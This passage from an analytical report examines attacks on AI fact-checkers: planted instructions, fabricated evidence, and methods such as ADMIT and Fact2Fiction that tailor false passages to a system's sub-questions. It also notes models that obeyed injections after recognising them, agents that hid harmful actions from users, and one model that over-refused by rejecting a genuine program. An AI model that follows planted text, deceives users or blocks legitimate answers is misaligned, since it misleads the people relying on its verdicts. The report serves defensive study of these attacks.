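| GPT-4o | 6, then 6 | 15, then 5 | 18, then 9 | 16, then 11 |
| o1-mini | 14, then 8 | 19, then 18 | 15, then 9 | 24, then 19 |

Each test used 100 claims, so a difference of a few percentage points could be chance. The gap between 39% for Llama, an openly available model from Meta, and 6% for GPT-4o is far too large to be chance. A developer who chose Llama for its price or openness would have taken on a much greater risk from this attack.

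Adding copies generally weakened the attack. Wu and colleagues note that planted instructions don't become more effective with more passages, but they do not explain why the rate for Llama on FEVER fell by more than half. Repetition may make an instruction easier to recognise as out of place. The extra copies may also have displaced so much genuine evidence that the model answered Not Enough Evidence, which doesn't count as a reversal.

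An experiment by He and colleagues gives a better idea of what the instruction itself contributes. Each planted passage is one fixed sentence that names the claim and the verdict to return. Repeating the claim might sway a model even without an instruction, so another of their attacks is a useful comparison. It simply posts the claim as evidence if the claim is false, or a denial if the claim is true. The difference between the two results is roughly the effect of the instruction.

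Both attacks were tested on DEFAME, InFact and a simple fact-checker that searches for the claim without splitting it. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024. These results are for a poisoning rate of 1% of the clean passages stored for each claim.

| Fact-checker | Claims attacked | Reversed by posting the claim or its denial | Reversed by planted instructions | Planted instructions as a share of retrieved evidence |
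|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 265 | 24.2% | 34.7% | 49.9% |
| DEFAME | 269 | 17.8% | 19.3% | 42.9% |
| InFact | 274 | 14.6% | 16.1% | 16.4% |

The planted instruction accounts for about 28 additional reversals on the simple fact-checker. On DEFAME and InFact it accounts for about four each, too few to distinguish from chance, especially as the models' answers varied from run to run. More passages did not help the attacker much. At a poisoning rate of 8%, planted instructions did better than posting without instructions by 13 points on the simple fact-checker and by 3 on DEFAME, but slightly worse on InFact (13.9% against 16.4%).

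On the two systems that split claims, then, the instruction added little. A filter that deleted the instruction from each passage but left the repeated claim in place would probably have prevented very few of these reversals. The effect on DEFAME seems slightly larger when measured by system fail rate. Instructions produced wrong verdicts of any kind on 39.4% of claims, against 34.9% for posting, though that gap almost disappears at the higher poisoning rates.

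### Why the instructions often failed

The figures from He and colleagues only partly support their suggestion that poor retrieval explains the result on DEFAME and InFact. InFact retrieved few of the planted passages, but they made up 42.9% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved, not much less than on the simple system. The instruction still had almost no effect on DEFAME. The planted sentence contains the claim, which helps it to rank, so poor retrieval is mainly a problem for instructions that don't mention the claim. A more likely reason is that the instruction asks for a verdict, while the model that reads the passage is often answering a narrower question instead of giving one. He and colleagues did not test this separately.

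Training models to resist planted instructions is another proposed reason, and the results from Wu and colleagues fit it better. All three of their models used the same retriever, so retrieval cannot explain why Llama followed so many more instructions than GPT-4o. But the models differ in other ways, and this experiment cannot separate the effect of such training from that of general ability.

Wu and colleagues add that planted instructions often fail to produce a plausible justification. This gives editors a chance to catch the error, though it does not lower the percentages in the tables, which count only labels. The same weakness may also protect a fact-checker that writes its reasons before its label. Once the model has written that the council closed the bridge for repainting, Refuted is the more natural label to write next.

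These results do not set an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The planted instructions in both studies had a fixed form, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed their own attack up to 50 rounds of revision against a stand-in fact-checker. The models date from 2024. Wording also makes a large difference. CorruptRAG, another attack in the same experiments, states the conclusion the attacker wants and describes the sources that contradict it as outdated. One such passage reversed 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts on FEVER and 50% on SciFact, compared with 6% and 18% for a bare command. Wu and colleagues classify CorruptRAG as a malicious instruction, but their example contains no command, so part of its advantage probably comes from fabricated evidence. An attacker can combine commands and fabricated evidence in whatever proportion works.

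### Resistance in current models

Developers now use system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests, to report how well their models resist planted instructions. Most of these resistance tests concern agents, models that take actions such as editing code or sending email. An attack usually counts as successful if the agent does something harmful that the user did not request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. An automated attacker called GPT-Red carried out the attacks, trying to make an agent go beyond the user's request. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so an attacker with different methods might do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one for browser agents and one from a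 more general test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which results varied greatly by task.

Gray Swan also ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the judges checked both that the agent had taken a harmful action and that its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

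| Model | Task | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Agent that reads third-party content | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
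| 13 models in the competition | Tool use, coding and computer use | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

None of these results concerns verdicts on claims. VentureBeat compared documents from four developers, and the uses tested were tools, coding, computer use, browsing and connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI stopped reporting a test named "Search and Function-Calling", which seems from its name to be closer to a fact-checker's work, because recent models had saturated it. The two figures for Opus 4.6, on coding and computer use, show how risky it would be to apply a rate from one task to another.

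The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repeated attempts therefore helped attackers a great deal, but apparently kept failing in some scenarios. Against a live fact-checker, each attempt means changing a page and waiting for the search engine to fetch it again. An attacker who builds a copy of the system around the same model can practise much faster.

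An operator also needs to know whether a published attack success rate includes the effect of the developer's own safeguards. In a browser test by Anthropic with an adaptive attacker, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% succeeded when improved safeguards were added. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 was nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. A fact-checker that uses the same model through different software may lack some of that protection.

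Agents' resistance to injection may not carry over fully to verdicts. A harmful action stands out because the user never asked for it, whereas Supported is always one of the answers a fact-checker may give. A model trained to refuse unrequested actions may also respond differently to a line about the council's outdated pages, since deciding which sources to believe is part of fact-checking. On the other hand, the Harwick instruction appears alongside six passages that refute the claim, while an agent reading a hostile email may have nothing that contradicts it.

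One of the competition's scenarios is more directly relevant to the summaries that some fact-checkers make before judging a claim. In this scenario, an assistant checks a user's email. The planted text is an instruction to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives a summary that looks complete. A fact-checker's summary could omit the council's notice in the same way.

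*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats, each page containing one of 100 instructions found on real sites. Small models followed the instruction in 8.0% of trials when they received the page as plain text, the form that many fact-checkers use. The other groups of models did so in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text trials. An operator who uses a small model to summarise pages and a stronger one to judge the claim may therefore be exposing the weaker model to the most hostile text. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an attack and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German, so a warning in the output does not show that the rest of it is sound. None of the instructions was written to alter a summary of evidence, and most were crude, so a targeted attack might succeed more often.

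## Fabricated evidence that gives no instructions

A fact-checker that ignores every planted instruction can still be misled by false evidence on a page. Suppose the Harwick blog reports that a consulting engineer found cracks in the deck. A fact-checker that gives this report weight is working as its developers intended, and it reaches the wrong verdict only because the report is false.

The rough model for planted instructions also fits false evidence. In that model, the clean Harwick evidence made Refuted 19 times as likely as Supported, and a hostile passage divided those odds by a factor k. For a report of cracks, a careful reader would set

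k = (g₁ + f) / (g₀ + f),

where g₁ is the chance that a genuine report like this would exist if the claim were true, g₀ is the chance if the claim were false, and f is the chance that someone would fabricate one in either case. With invented values of 0.5 for g₁ and 0.01 for g₀, a reader who never considers fabrication (f = 0) gets a k of 50. The odds of Refuted fall from 19 to 0.38, and Supported becomes the likelier verdict at 72%. If the reader puts f at just 0.05, k drops to about 9 and Refuted keeps a probability of 67%.

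This formula shows what language models would need to estimate, though they do not work through it. An attacker can raise k by making a passage look more like a genuine report. Most clues to f come from outside the passage: who runs the site, when the page appeared and who would gain from the claim.

### Attacks before 2025

*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) considered an attacker who could add machine-written documents to the evidence collection or alter documents already in it. Both attacks made fact-checkers considerably less accurate. Those fact-checkers used small models trained specifically for the task, and systems have changed so much since then that the size of the drop is now mainly of historical interest. The distinction between adding and altering still matters, because an intruder who rewrites the Harwick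 council's closure notice also removes the best counter-evidence.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, also assumed an attacker who could change the evidence collection, and sorted attacks by purpose. Some attacks plant misleading evidence, while others hide the relevant evidence so that the fact-checker cannot reach a conclusion. They counted an attack that hides evidence as successful if it changed the verdict to Not Enough Evidence.

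The best-known attack of this period, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), targeted systems that answer questions. It assumed an attacker who can add a few texts per question but cannot read the collection or query the model. The attacker knows the retriever's inner workings in one version but not in the other. Each hostile text had to be retrieved and had to make the model give the attacker's answer when that text was its only context. Without access to the retriever, five texts per question produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one set of questions, in a collection of about 2.7 million texts.

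Testing a text on its own doesn't show whether it would mislead a fact-checker, because a text that convinces a model with nothing else to read can still fail beside six passages that contradict it. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming that hostile text makes up most of what the model reads, that the system has no reliable sources, and that nobody asks the system for reasons.

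### Practising against genuine evidence

Wu and colleagues designed the ADMIT attack for a fact-checker that does find reliable sources. The attacker, who has no access to the target system, first collects genuine passages that contradict the false verdict the attacker wants, either through an ordinary web search or by drawing on a language model's stored knowledge. A language model then drafts a false passage of up to 50 words, and a stand-in fact-checker judges the claim using both the draft and the genuine passages. If the stand-in still returns the right verdict, the language model revises the draft and the stand-in judges the claim again.

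This took little effort. In a trial on 100 general claims, the first draft reversed the stand-in's verdict on 41 claims, and a draft succeeded within five attempts on 65, at an average cost of about one US cent each.

In one of their examples, the attacker wanted support for the claim that the capital of the Netherlands is not Amsterdam. Flat denials failed, as did several unrelated stories. The attacker succeeded by conceding Amsterdam's constitutional status and stressing that the government sits in The Hague, a fact already in the genuine evidence. In the Harwick case, the attacker would similarly concede the repainting but present it as part of a repair to cracks. The council's notice and the contractor's page would then no longer seem to contradict the claim, and only the inspection summary would directly contradict it.

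Like their test of planted instructions, the main experiment used 100 claims from each of the four collections and one to five hostile passages per claim, but it covered 11 models and either five or ten retrieved passages. Their reported poisoning rate of under one in a million applies only to the general and climate collections, which each have about 5.4 million passages. The science collection has 5,183, so five hostile passages make up about one in a thousand.

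The headline success rate of 86% matches the average for tests with five hostile passages per claim and five retrieved passages. In nearly all of these tests, the retriever selected at least 89% of the hostile passages, which left almost no genuine evidence. The result therefore mostly confirms that models accept evidence when nothing contradicts it.

When the system retrieved ten passages, about half were genuine even with all five hostile ones present. In this harder setting, Wu and colleagues report success rates of 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and 65% for commercial models. Their detailed results also include cases with a single hostile passage among the ten. The table averages these detailed results over the four collections, so its figures for five hostile passages are slightly higher than the ones they quote.

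| Models | One hostile passage among ten | Five hostile passages among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models (Mistral, Llama, Qwen) | 56% | 81% |
| Three reasoning models (o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ) | 50% | 71% |
| Three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 39% | 69% |

The first column matters more for most operators, because an attacker who can get one page into the search results may well be unable to get five in. Its results range from 21% for GPT-4o on health claims to 69% for Qwen2.5-32B on general claims. Even at the lowest rate, one passage of up to 50 words overturned about a fifth of the stable baseline verdicts that the model had reached on clean evidence, whether or not those verdicts were correct.

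The same experiments allow a direct comparison between false evidence and planted instructions. These are GPT-4o's averages over the four collections, again with ten retrieved passages.

| Hostile text | One passage | Five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 14% | 8% |
| False passage written in one attempt | 19% | 46% |
| Statement that contrary sources are outdated (CorruptRAG) | 35% | 43% |
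| False passages from PoisonedRAG | 27% | 57% |
| False passages from ADMIT | 38% | 68% |

Unlike the planted instruction, each kind of false evidence became more effective as its share of the evidence grew, as expected if the model treats every extra passage as further support. ADMIT scored about 11 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG, apparently because it practises against genuine counter-evidence. It had no clear advantage on health claims with one false passage, where ADMIT, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG all scored between 21% and 24%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 claims.

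In these tests, GPT-4o wrote the hostile passages and served as both the stand-in and the target, so the attacker practised on the same model it was attacking. When the open model Qwen2.5-32B replaced GPT-4o as writer and stand-in, the attack still reversed 62% of GPT-4o's verdicts, compared with 61% before. Keeping the choice of model secret would therefore give an operator little protection against this attack.

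The models' justifications are harder to assess because Wu and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They report that every successful reversal came with reasons that fitted the false verdict and showed no sign of manipulation, but elsewhere they describe models that returned the false verdict while expressing doubts about the evidence. Operators can still use the second observation, since a definite label with a hedged explanation is worth sending to an editor.

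The models saw only the text of each passage, without its publisher, web address or date. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is the main one apart from the fixed collections and the age of the models. If a passage attributed its story to a national health agency, the model could not detect that the passage came from a week-old blog. A fact-checker in real use usually has that information, but it helps only if the fact-checker uses it.

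### False pages among search results

More recent experiments have given models search tools and full search results, including titles and URLs. They test newer models and a more realistic way of reading the web, though they measure something slightly different from a verdict.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, built four small artificial internets, each with about 20 websites and its own invented events, so that a model could not answer from memory. Together they held thousands of articles, and about 43% of the sites were unreliable by design. Models attempted each of 587 questions ten times and could search and read as much as they liked before answering. In the hostile condition, the only change was a single false article at the top of the first search's results, tailored to the question and containing invented statistics, studies or similar details.

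| Model | Correct answers, normal search | Correct answers, one false article | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

Two smaller models hardly used the search tool and scored close to zero in both conditions, so they say nothing about the attack.

The models did little extra searching in response to the contradiction. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question in normal conditions and 6.61 with the false article present. The models remained confident in their wrong answers. In a small sample from one of the artificial internets, people answered 98% of questions correctly in normal conditions and 93% with the false article, which suggests that the correct answers could still be found.

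Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they placed the false article only at the top. The models may instead have relied on it because it answered the exact question in one place, while the true answer may have been spread over several articles. The researchers also did not ask the models to examine sources critically, as the operator of a fact-checker presumably would.

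Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models on 44 requests for advice about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular product or service. The researchers replaced either the first or the first three of ten real Google results with hostile versions. They published nothing on the web and assumed that the attacker had already reached those positions.

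The table gives the share of requests in which the model made the attacker's recommendation. Each model received each attack 44 times, so 2.3% is one request.

| What the attacker supplied | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with an instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Hidden text with false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| False search summary for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
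| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% | 2.3% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% | 2.3% |

The first two rows are the cleanest available comparison between instructions and false evidence, because the visible page and the hiding places were identical and only the wording of the hidden text differed. Across all 13 models, instructions worked in 2 of 572 cases and false facts in 14. The difference is in the same direction as the results from Wu and colleagues, but 8 of those 14 cases came from Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison is weak evidence about the other models.

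Differences between models were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the attacker's recommendation, GPT-5.4-mini made it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash made it in 31.4% overall. The recommendation rates also understate the attack's influence. When the three mutually citing pages did not produce the recommendation, 15% of the answers still moved markedly towards the attacker's goal. In a fact-checker, a similar shift might change the label from Refuted to Not Enough Evidence, or weaken the justification without changing the label.

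The success rates could be higher or lower for fact-checking verdicts than for product advice, and nobody has repeated this experiment with verdicts. The model in these tests had many acceptable products to choose from, and an unfamiliar brand had to compete with known ones. A fact-checker has only a few labels to choose from and often starts with no leaning toward any of them.

Comments under other people's posts can also carry false evidence. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) studied personal assistants that summarise social media every day and save notes for later. The 7,000 test comments expressed a slanted opinion on a chosen topic and contained no instructions. When the user later asked about the topic, at least 96% of the answers from six smaller models took the attacker's side, as did 91% of GPT-5.5's answers on two kinds of task.

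These rates depend on the user first installing a summarising add-on written by the attacker, which picks out the attacker's comments and stores them so that the assistant will recall them. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how strongly stored opinions affect later answers than of how often an ordinary comment would be stored. The result still matters to an operator whose fact-checker keeps summaries from earlier claims. If a summary of the Harwick forum thread loses its source, a stranger's comment may reappear months later looking like the fact-checker's own finding.

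### What makes false evidence persuasive

Many of the successful passages in these studies cite an authority such as a ministry, a university or a news agency. They also tend to give specific details, and many are framed as corrections to older information. A false Harwick passage with all three features would describe a recent statement by a named inspector, with a date and a measurement, withdrawing an earlier report that the deck was sound. Because the features usually appear together, the experiments provide less evidence about each one than the examples suggest.

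*Authority.* The closest Chen and colleagues came to testing authority separately was a page that imitates an institution, which succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average. They did not test the same page without its false credentials, so the credentials' contribution is unknown. Another of their tests gives some reason to doubt that contribution, because on Gemini 3 Flash a single page from the set designed to look like independent agreement succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the institutional imitation.

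The surrounding software also changes how much weight a model gives to apparent authority. When Chen and colleagues ran the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, the institutional imitation became 31.8 percentage points more successful against Gemini 3 Flash, but 11.4 points less successful against DeepSeek V4 Flash and 9.1 points less successful against MiniMax M2.7. The researchers did not identify which part of the program caused these changes. An operator who changes the instructions or tools around a model therefore needs to test it again, even if the model stays the same.

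*Specific detail.* Shah and Ozgur tested only detailed false articles, with no vague versions for comparison. Wu and colleagues varied the maximum length of their passages between 20 and 60 words, which limits how much detail can fit. Success changed little overall, but on health and science claims it rose by about two points for every ten extra words. This is weak evidence that detail has a small effect, partly because length is a poor measure of detail, since one precise number takes up a single word.

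CorruptRAG's passages state that contrary sources are outdated. Against GPT-4o, one such passage did clearly better than one false passage written in a single attempt, though with five passages the two methods were about equal. The claim of recency may explain the difference, but the retriever also selected CorruptRAG's passages more reliably. Such a claim is at least easy to check in principle, because both the page announcing the latest findings and the council's notice have publication dates.

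*Agreement between sources.* The evidence on agreement is better. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of hostile pages and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page supporting the attacker's product, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Adding copies of the same institutional page brought almost no gain. The position of the pages among the ten results had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that a high rank persuades models, but it comes from one model and a different task.

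The odds formula shows why false agreement is so useful to an attacker. If three pages each have a k of 3 and their authors worked independently, the pages divide the odds by 27. If one person wrote all three, the right divisor is close to 3, because the second and third pages add almost nothing. A model that cannot recognise the common author will use a divisor nearer to 27. The same mistake can happen without an attacker. In the Harwick evidence, the blog repeats the forum post, and a careless reader would count both.

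### Counter-evidence and stronger reasoning

Finding good evidence and using a model that reasons well each give a fact-checker partial protection against fabricated evidence.

Counter-evidence kept some verdicts from changing. In one test, a hostile passage described a leaked report of stable sea levels around Tuvalu. In its response, o1-mini mentioned the report, compared it with a tide gauge record of a 3.9 mm annual rise, and kept the verdict at Refuted. The tide gauge record was genuine and addressed the same fact directly, with a number. In the Harwick evidence set, the inspection summary serves the same purpose, while the notice about repainting only offers a different reason for the closure.

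Retrieving more passages did not have the same benefit. With one hostile passage per claim, the 11 models gave a reversed verdict in 46% of cases when the system retrieved five passages and in 50% when it retrieved ten. The additional passages ranked lower and many were probably less relevant, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from better evidence. But operators should not expect to offset a hostile passage simply by retrieving more results.

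The attack's success also depends on what the model already knows. Wu and colleagues divided general claims by whether the model's own answer, its verdict on clean evidence and the correct verdict agreed. The attack succeeded 52% of the time when all three agreed, and 75% when the model's own answer differed from its verdict on the clean evidence. The rate rose to 98% when neither the model nor the evidence could settle the claim. In those cases, success can only mean turning an undecided verdict into a definite one.

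A model probably knows nothing about a local footbridge, so the Harwick claim would belong in the 75% group. On the evening of the closure, before the council had posted its notice, the claim would belong in the 98% group. Prior knowledge therefore protects best on settled facts that the model could have judged without searching, where a fact-checker is least useful.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable than other kinds, but their figures show this only in comparison with commercial models. The open models did worse than the reasoning models. The closest match in their data is between QwQ, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same developer. One hostile passage among ten reversed 56% of QwQ's verdicts and 59% of Qwen's, and five reversed 78% and 87%. Reasoning seems to have helped a little, but far too little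 to protect the model.

A model that reasons about its evidence can also reason from false evidence. If the evidence set contains a detailed false report of cracks in the bridge, careful reasoning may just produce a better explanation of why the council would close it. Shah and Ozgur's results are consistent with this, since GPT-5 was the most accurate model in both conditions and still lost 72% of its correct answers.

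The strongest reason for optimism is that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, resisted nearly every attack in the product tests, though apparently in different ways. Claude often identified the hostile results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per request on average, and Chen and colleagues think it relied on prior knowledge. That works well for established products but would be of little use for Harwick.

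In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude which add-on to install for an agent program, and supplied three false pages about an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases. Claude never recommended it, but with clean search results it also refused to give a useful answer in all ten cases, and in eight it rejected the genuine program or its add-ons. This extreme caution may be specific to that program, because Claude showed no such rejection in small tests on other software. A fact-checker that behaved this way would label true claims about new subjects Not Enough Evidence.

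Telling the model to be sceptical is easy and appears to help. Chen and colleagues added a general security prompt that asked models to examine sources, compare them and watch for injected text. Attack success rates fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Asking the same model to review its finished answer looks less promising. When attacks on consumer technology requests succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that had not been told about the attack rated them at 0.30. Operators who want a justification checked should therefore probably use a different model.

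## Attacks on fact-checkers that split a claim into questions

False evidence is somewhat less effective when a fact-checker breaks a claim into parts and searches for each one separately. However, an attacker who prepares for the parts can remove this protection.

### Separate questions, separate searches

InFact runs a separate search for each sub-question and answers the question from the passages it finds. The model then judges the claim from all the answers together.

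DEFAME (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) checks a claim in rounds, without a fixed list of questions, and keeps a running report. In each round, the model plans a few searches, summarises the useful results and reasons about the claim from the summaries. If its verdict is Not Enough Evidence, it plans new searches, up to three rounds in total. Any other verdict ends the search, and the model writes a short justification with links. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one round, accuracy on 300 recent claims fell from 69.7% to 63.3%.

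InFact is a version of DEFAME that the DEFAME team adapted to produce question-and-answer pairs, because the competition it entered and won scored them. An attack that works on both systems is therefore weaker evidence about other designs than an attack that works on two unrelated systems would be.

He and colleagues illustrate the benefit of splitting with the claim "Sean Connery refused to be in an Apple commercial in a letter". PoisonedRAG, the earlier attack on question-answering systems, generates false evidence about the claim as a whole, such as a report that Connery's friends confirm the letter. But when a fact-checker splits the claim, one of the questions may be what kind of source first published the story. The retriever is unlikely to select the false report for this question because the report doesn't answer it. Genuine pages trace the letter to Scoopertino, a satirical website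 that invents news about Apple. The fact-checker then has an answer that explains where the story came from, even if the false report has corrupted its other answers.

In the Harwick case, a sub-question about who first reported the cracks would lead to the forum post, whose author had seen only lines in the old paint. A false page stating that cracks closed the bridge would not change the answer to that sub-question.

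How much this helps depends on how the model combines the answers. Suppose a hostile passage has a 60% chance of corrupting each of three sub-questions, independently of the others. If one honest answer is enough to refute the claim, the attacker needs all three, and the chance of success is

0.6³ = 22%.

If the model follows the majority, the attacker needs only two of the three, and the chance is

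3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%,

which is slightly worse for the fact-checker than asking a single question. Splitting therefore protects best when one of the sub-questions can overturn the rest, as the question about the satirical source does.

In the experiments, splitting claims lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by between 7 and 15 percentage points. When the number of poisoned items was 1% of the clean items stored for each claim, PoisonedRAG reversed 42.4% of verdicts on a simple fact-checker that searches for the whole claim, 33.5% on DEFAME and 35.8% on InFact. At 8%, the figures were 57.4%, 42.4% and 45.3%. PoisonedRAG still reversed at least a third of the verdicts when claims were split, so He and colleagues go too far in describing earlier attacks as failing against systems that split claims.

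The reduction seems to have different causes in the two systems. At the 1% rate, PoisonedRAG's passages made up 69.1% of the evidence that the simple fact-checker retrieved but only 24.7% of what InFact retrieved, as expected if the passages failed to match many of the sub-questions. They still made up 65.6% of what DEFAME retrieved, but they misled it less often than the simple fact-checker, perhaps because they did not answer the model's question at that point.

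### Preparing for the parts

Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues designed for these systems, first has a language model split the claim into up to ten sub-questions, much as a fact-checker would. These don't have to match the fact-checker's own sub-questions exactly, since the attack also works on DEFAME, which doesn't produce such a list.

The attacker's model then chooses a false answer to every sub-question before it writes any evidence, which keeps the passages consistent. Otherwise, one hostile passage might report that an inspection of the Harwick footbridge found cracks while another stated that no inspection had taken place, and the contradiction could discredit both.

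To choose these answers, the attacker submits the claim in advance and studies the justification. In one example, a fact-checker refutes the claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening, because the bill leaves people free to grow their own food. The attacker learns from this which point a false answer has to contradict. The justification also shows that the verdict depends on the text of the bill and hardly on the public reaction, so the attacker can use more of the false passages to answer the question about the text. For Harwick, the justification would probably cite the inspection summary and the council's notice. The attacker would then concentrate on the inspection and the reason for the closure, and give little attention to whether the bridge is closed, which nobody disputes.

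Finally, the attacker predicts the fact-checker's searches for each sub-question and matches the passages to those searches so that the retriever ranks the passages highly.

The test used the 500 development claims of AVeriTeC. The correct verdict is Supported or Refuted for 427 of them. He and colleagues attacked only those that each system had already judged correctly, which was 265 to 274 claims depending on the system, or about 63% of the 427. Both the attack and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o-mini. At the 1% rate, each claim had about eight hostile items of at most 30 words each.

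The table gives the results at that rate, including those for versions of Fact2Fiction with one component removed. Each cell shows the share of verdicts reversed, followed by the share of retrieved evidence that was malicious.

| Attack | DEFAME | InFact | Simple fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5%, 65.6% | 35.8%, 24.7% | 42.4%, 69.1% |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4%, 64.8% | 46.0%, 25.4% | 43.4%, 68.1% |
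| Without answers tailored to the justification | 40.9%, 63.6% | 43.4%, 25.3% | 38.5%, 65.5% |
| Without extra passages for the decisive sub-questions | 34.6%, 62.4% | 33.6%, 24.8% | 34.3%, 63.6% |
| Without matching to likely searches | 39.4%, 64.4% | 43.4%, 24.6% | 42.3%, 67.7% |

Fact2Fiction did about as well on the two systems that split claims as PoisonedRAG did on the one that doesn't, so splitting gave no measurable protection against an attacker who had prepared for the separate questions. On InFact, 65.3% of the attacked claims ended with a wrong verdict of some kind. Fact2Fiction beat PoisonedRAG by 8.9 points on DEFAME and 10.2 on InFact, although the paper's text gives 9.2 for InFact, which contradicts its table.

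Fact2Fiction's lead over PoisonedRAG grew as the attacker added passages. At a poisoning rate of 8%, Fact2Fiction reversed 63.6% of DEFAME's verdicts and 59.9% of InFact's, whereas PoisonedRAG's success on DEFAME had already stopped rising at 4%. PoisonedRAG needed a rate of 16% to match Fact2Fiction's results at 2% on DEFAME and 1% on InFact. When Fact2Fiction's passages were not matched to likely searches, its success at 8% fell by 14.2 percentage points on DEFAME and 12.1 on InFact, compared with about 3 points on each at 1%. Neither rewording the claim nor a filter that looks for clusters of similar passages stopped the attack.

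The comparison may slightly favor Fact2Fiction, because its formula rounds up the number of passages for each sub-question, so the total can exceed eight. Unless the code trims the surplus, Fact2Fiction had a few more passages than PoisonedRAG, though these did not noticeably increase its share of the evidence.

The choice of model made a bigger difference. When He and colleagues ran DEFAME on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o-mini, Fact2Fiction's success at 1% fell to 24.4% and 25.5%, and its lead over PoisonedRAG shrank to between 3 and 4 points. GPT-4o-mini seems to be an easy target, even for attacks written by other models. When DEFAME ran on GPT-4o-mini, passages written by Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed 41.6% of its verdicts, and passages written by DeepSeek-V3 reversed 50.9%. The drop on the other two models is therefore probably not explained by the attacker still using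 GPT-4o-mini. At 8%, Fact2Fiction still reversed about 46% of verdicts on each of those two models. None of these models is current, and newer ones might do better.

Small differences in these results should be read with caution, because two tables report different figures (33.5% and 25.2%) for what appears to be the same set-up, PoisonedRAG on DEFAME at 1%.

### A quarter of the evidence, nearly half the verdicts

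At the 1% rate, Fact2Fiction reversed more of InFact's verdicts than DEFAME's, even though hostile passages made up only 25.4% of the evidence on InFact, compared with 64.8% on DEFAME. InFact's share is lower at least partly because it searches for every sub-question on its list and so collects more passages, which makes the same eight hostile ones a smaller part of the total. If each of the eight appeared exactly once, the percentages would correspond to about 12 retrieved passages on DEFAME and 31 on InFact.

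Hostile passages can be a small share of the evidence overall but a large share of the evidence for one sub-question. Suppose a fact-checker asks six sub-questions about the Harwick footbridge and retrieves five passages for each. Eight hostile passages would make up 27% of the 30. But if five of them were about the inspection, they could be all the evidence retrieved for that sub-question, and the model would conclude from unanimous evidence that an inspector had found cracks.

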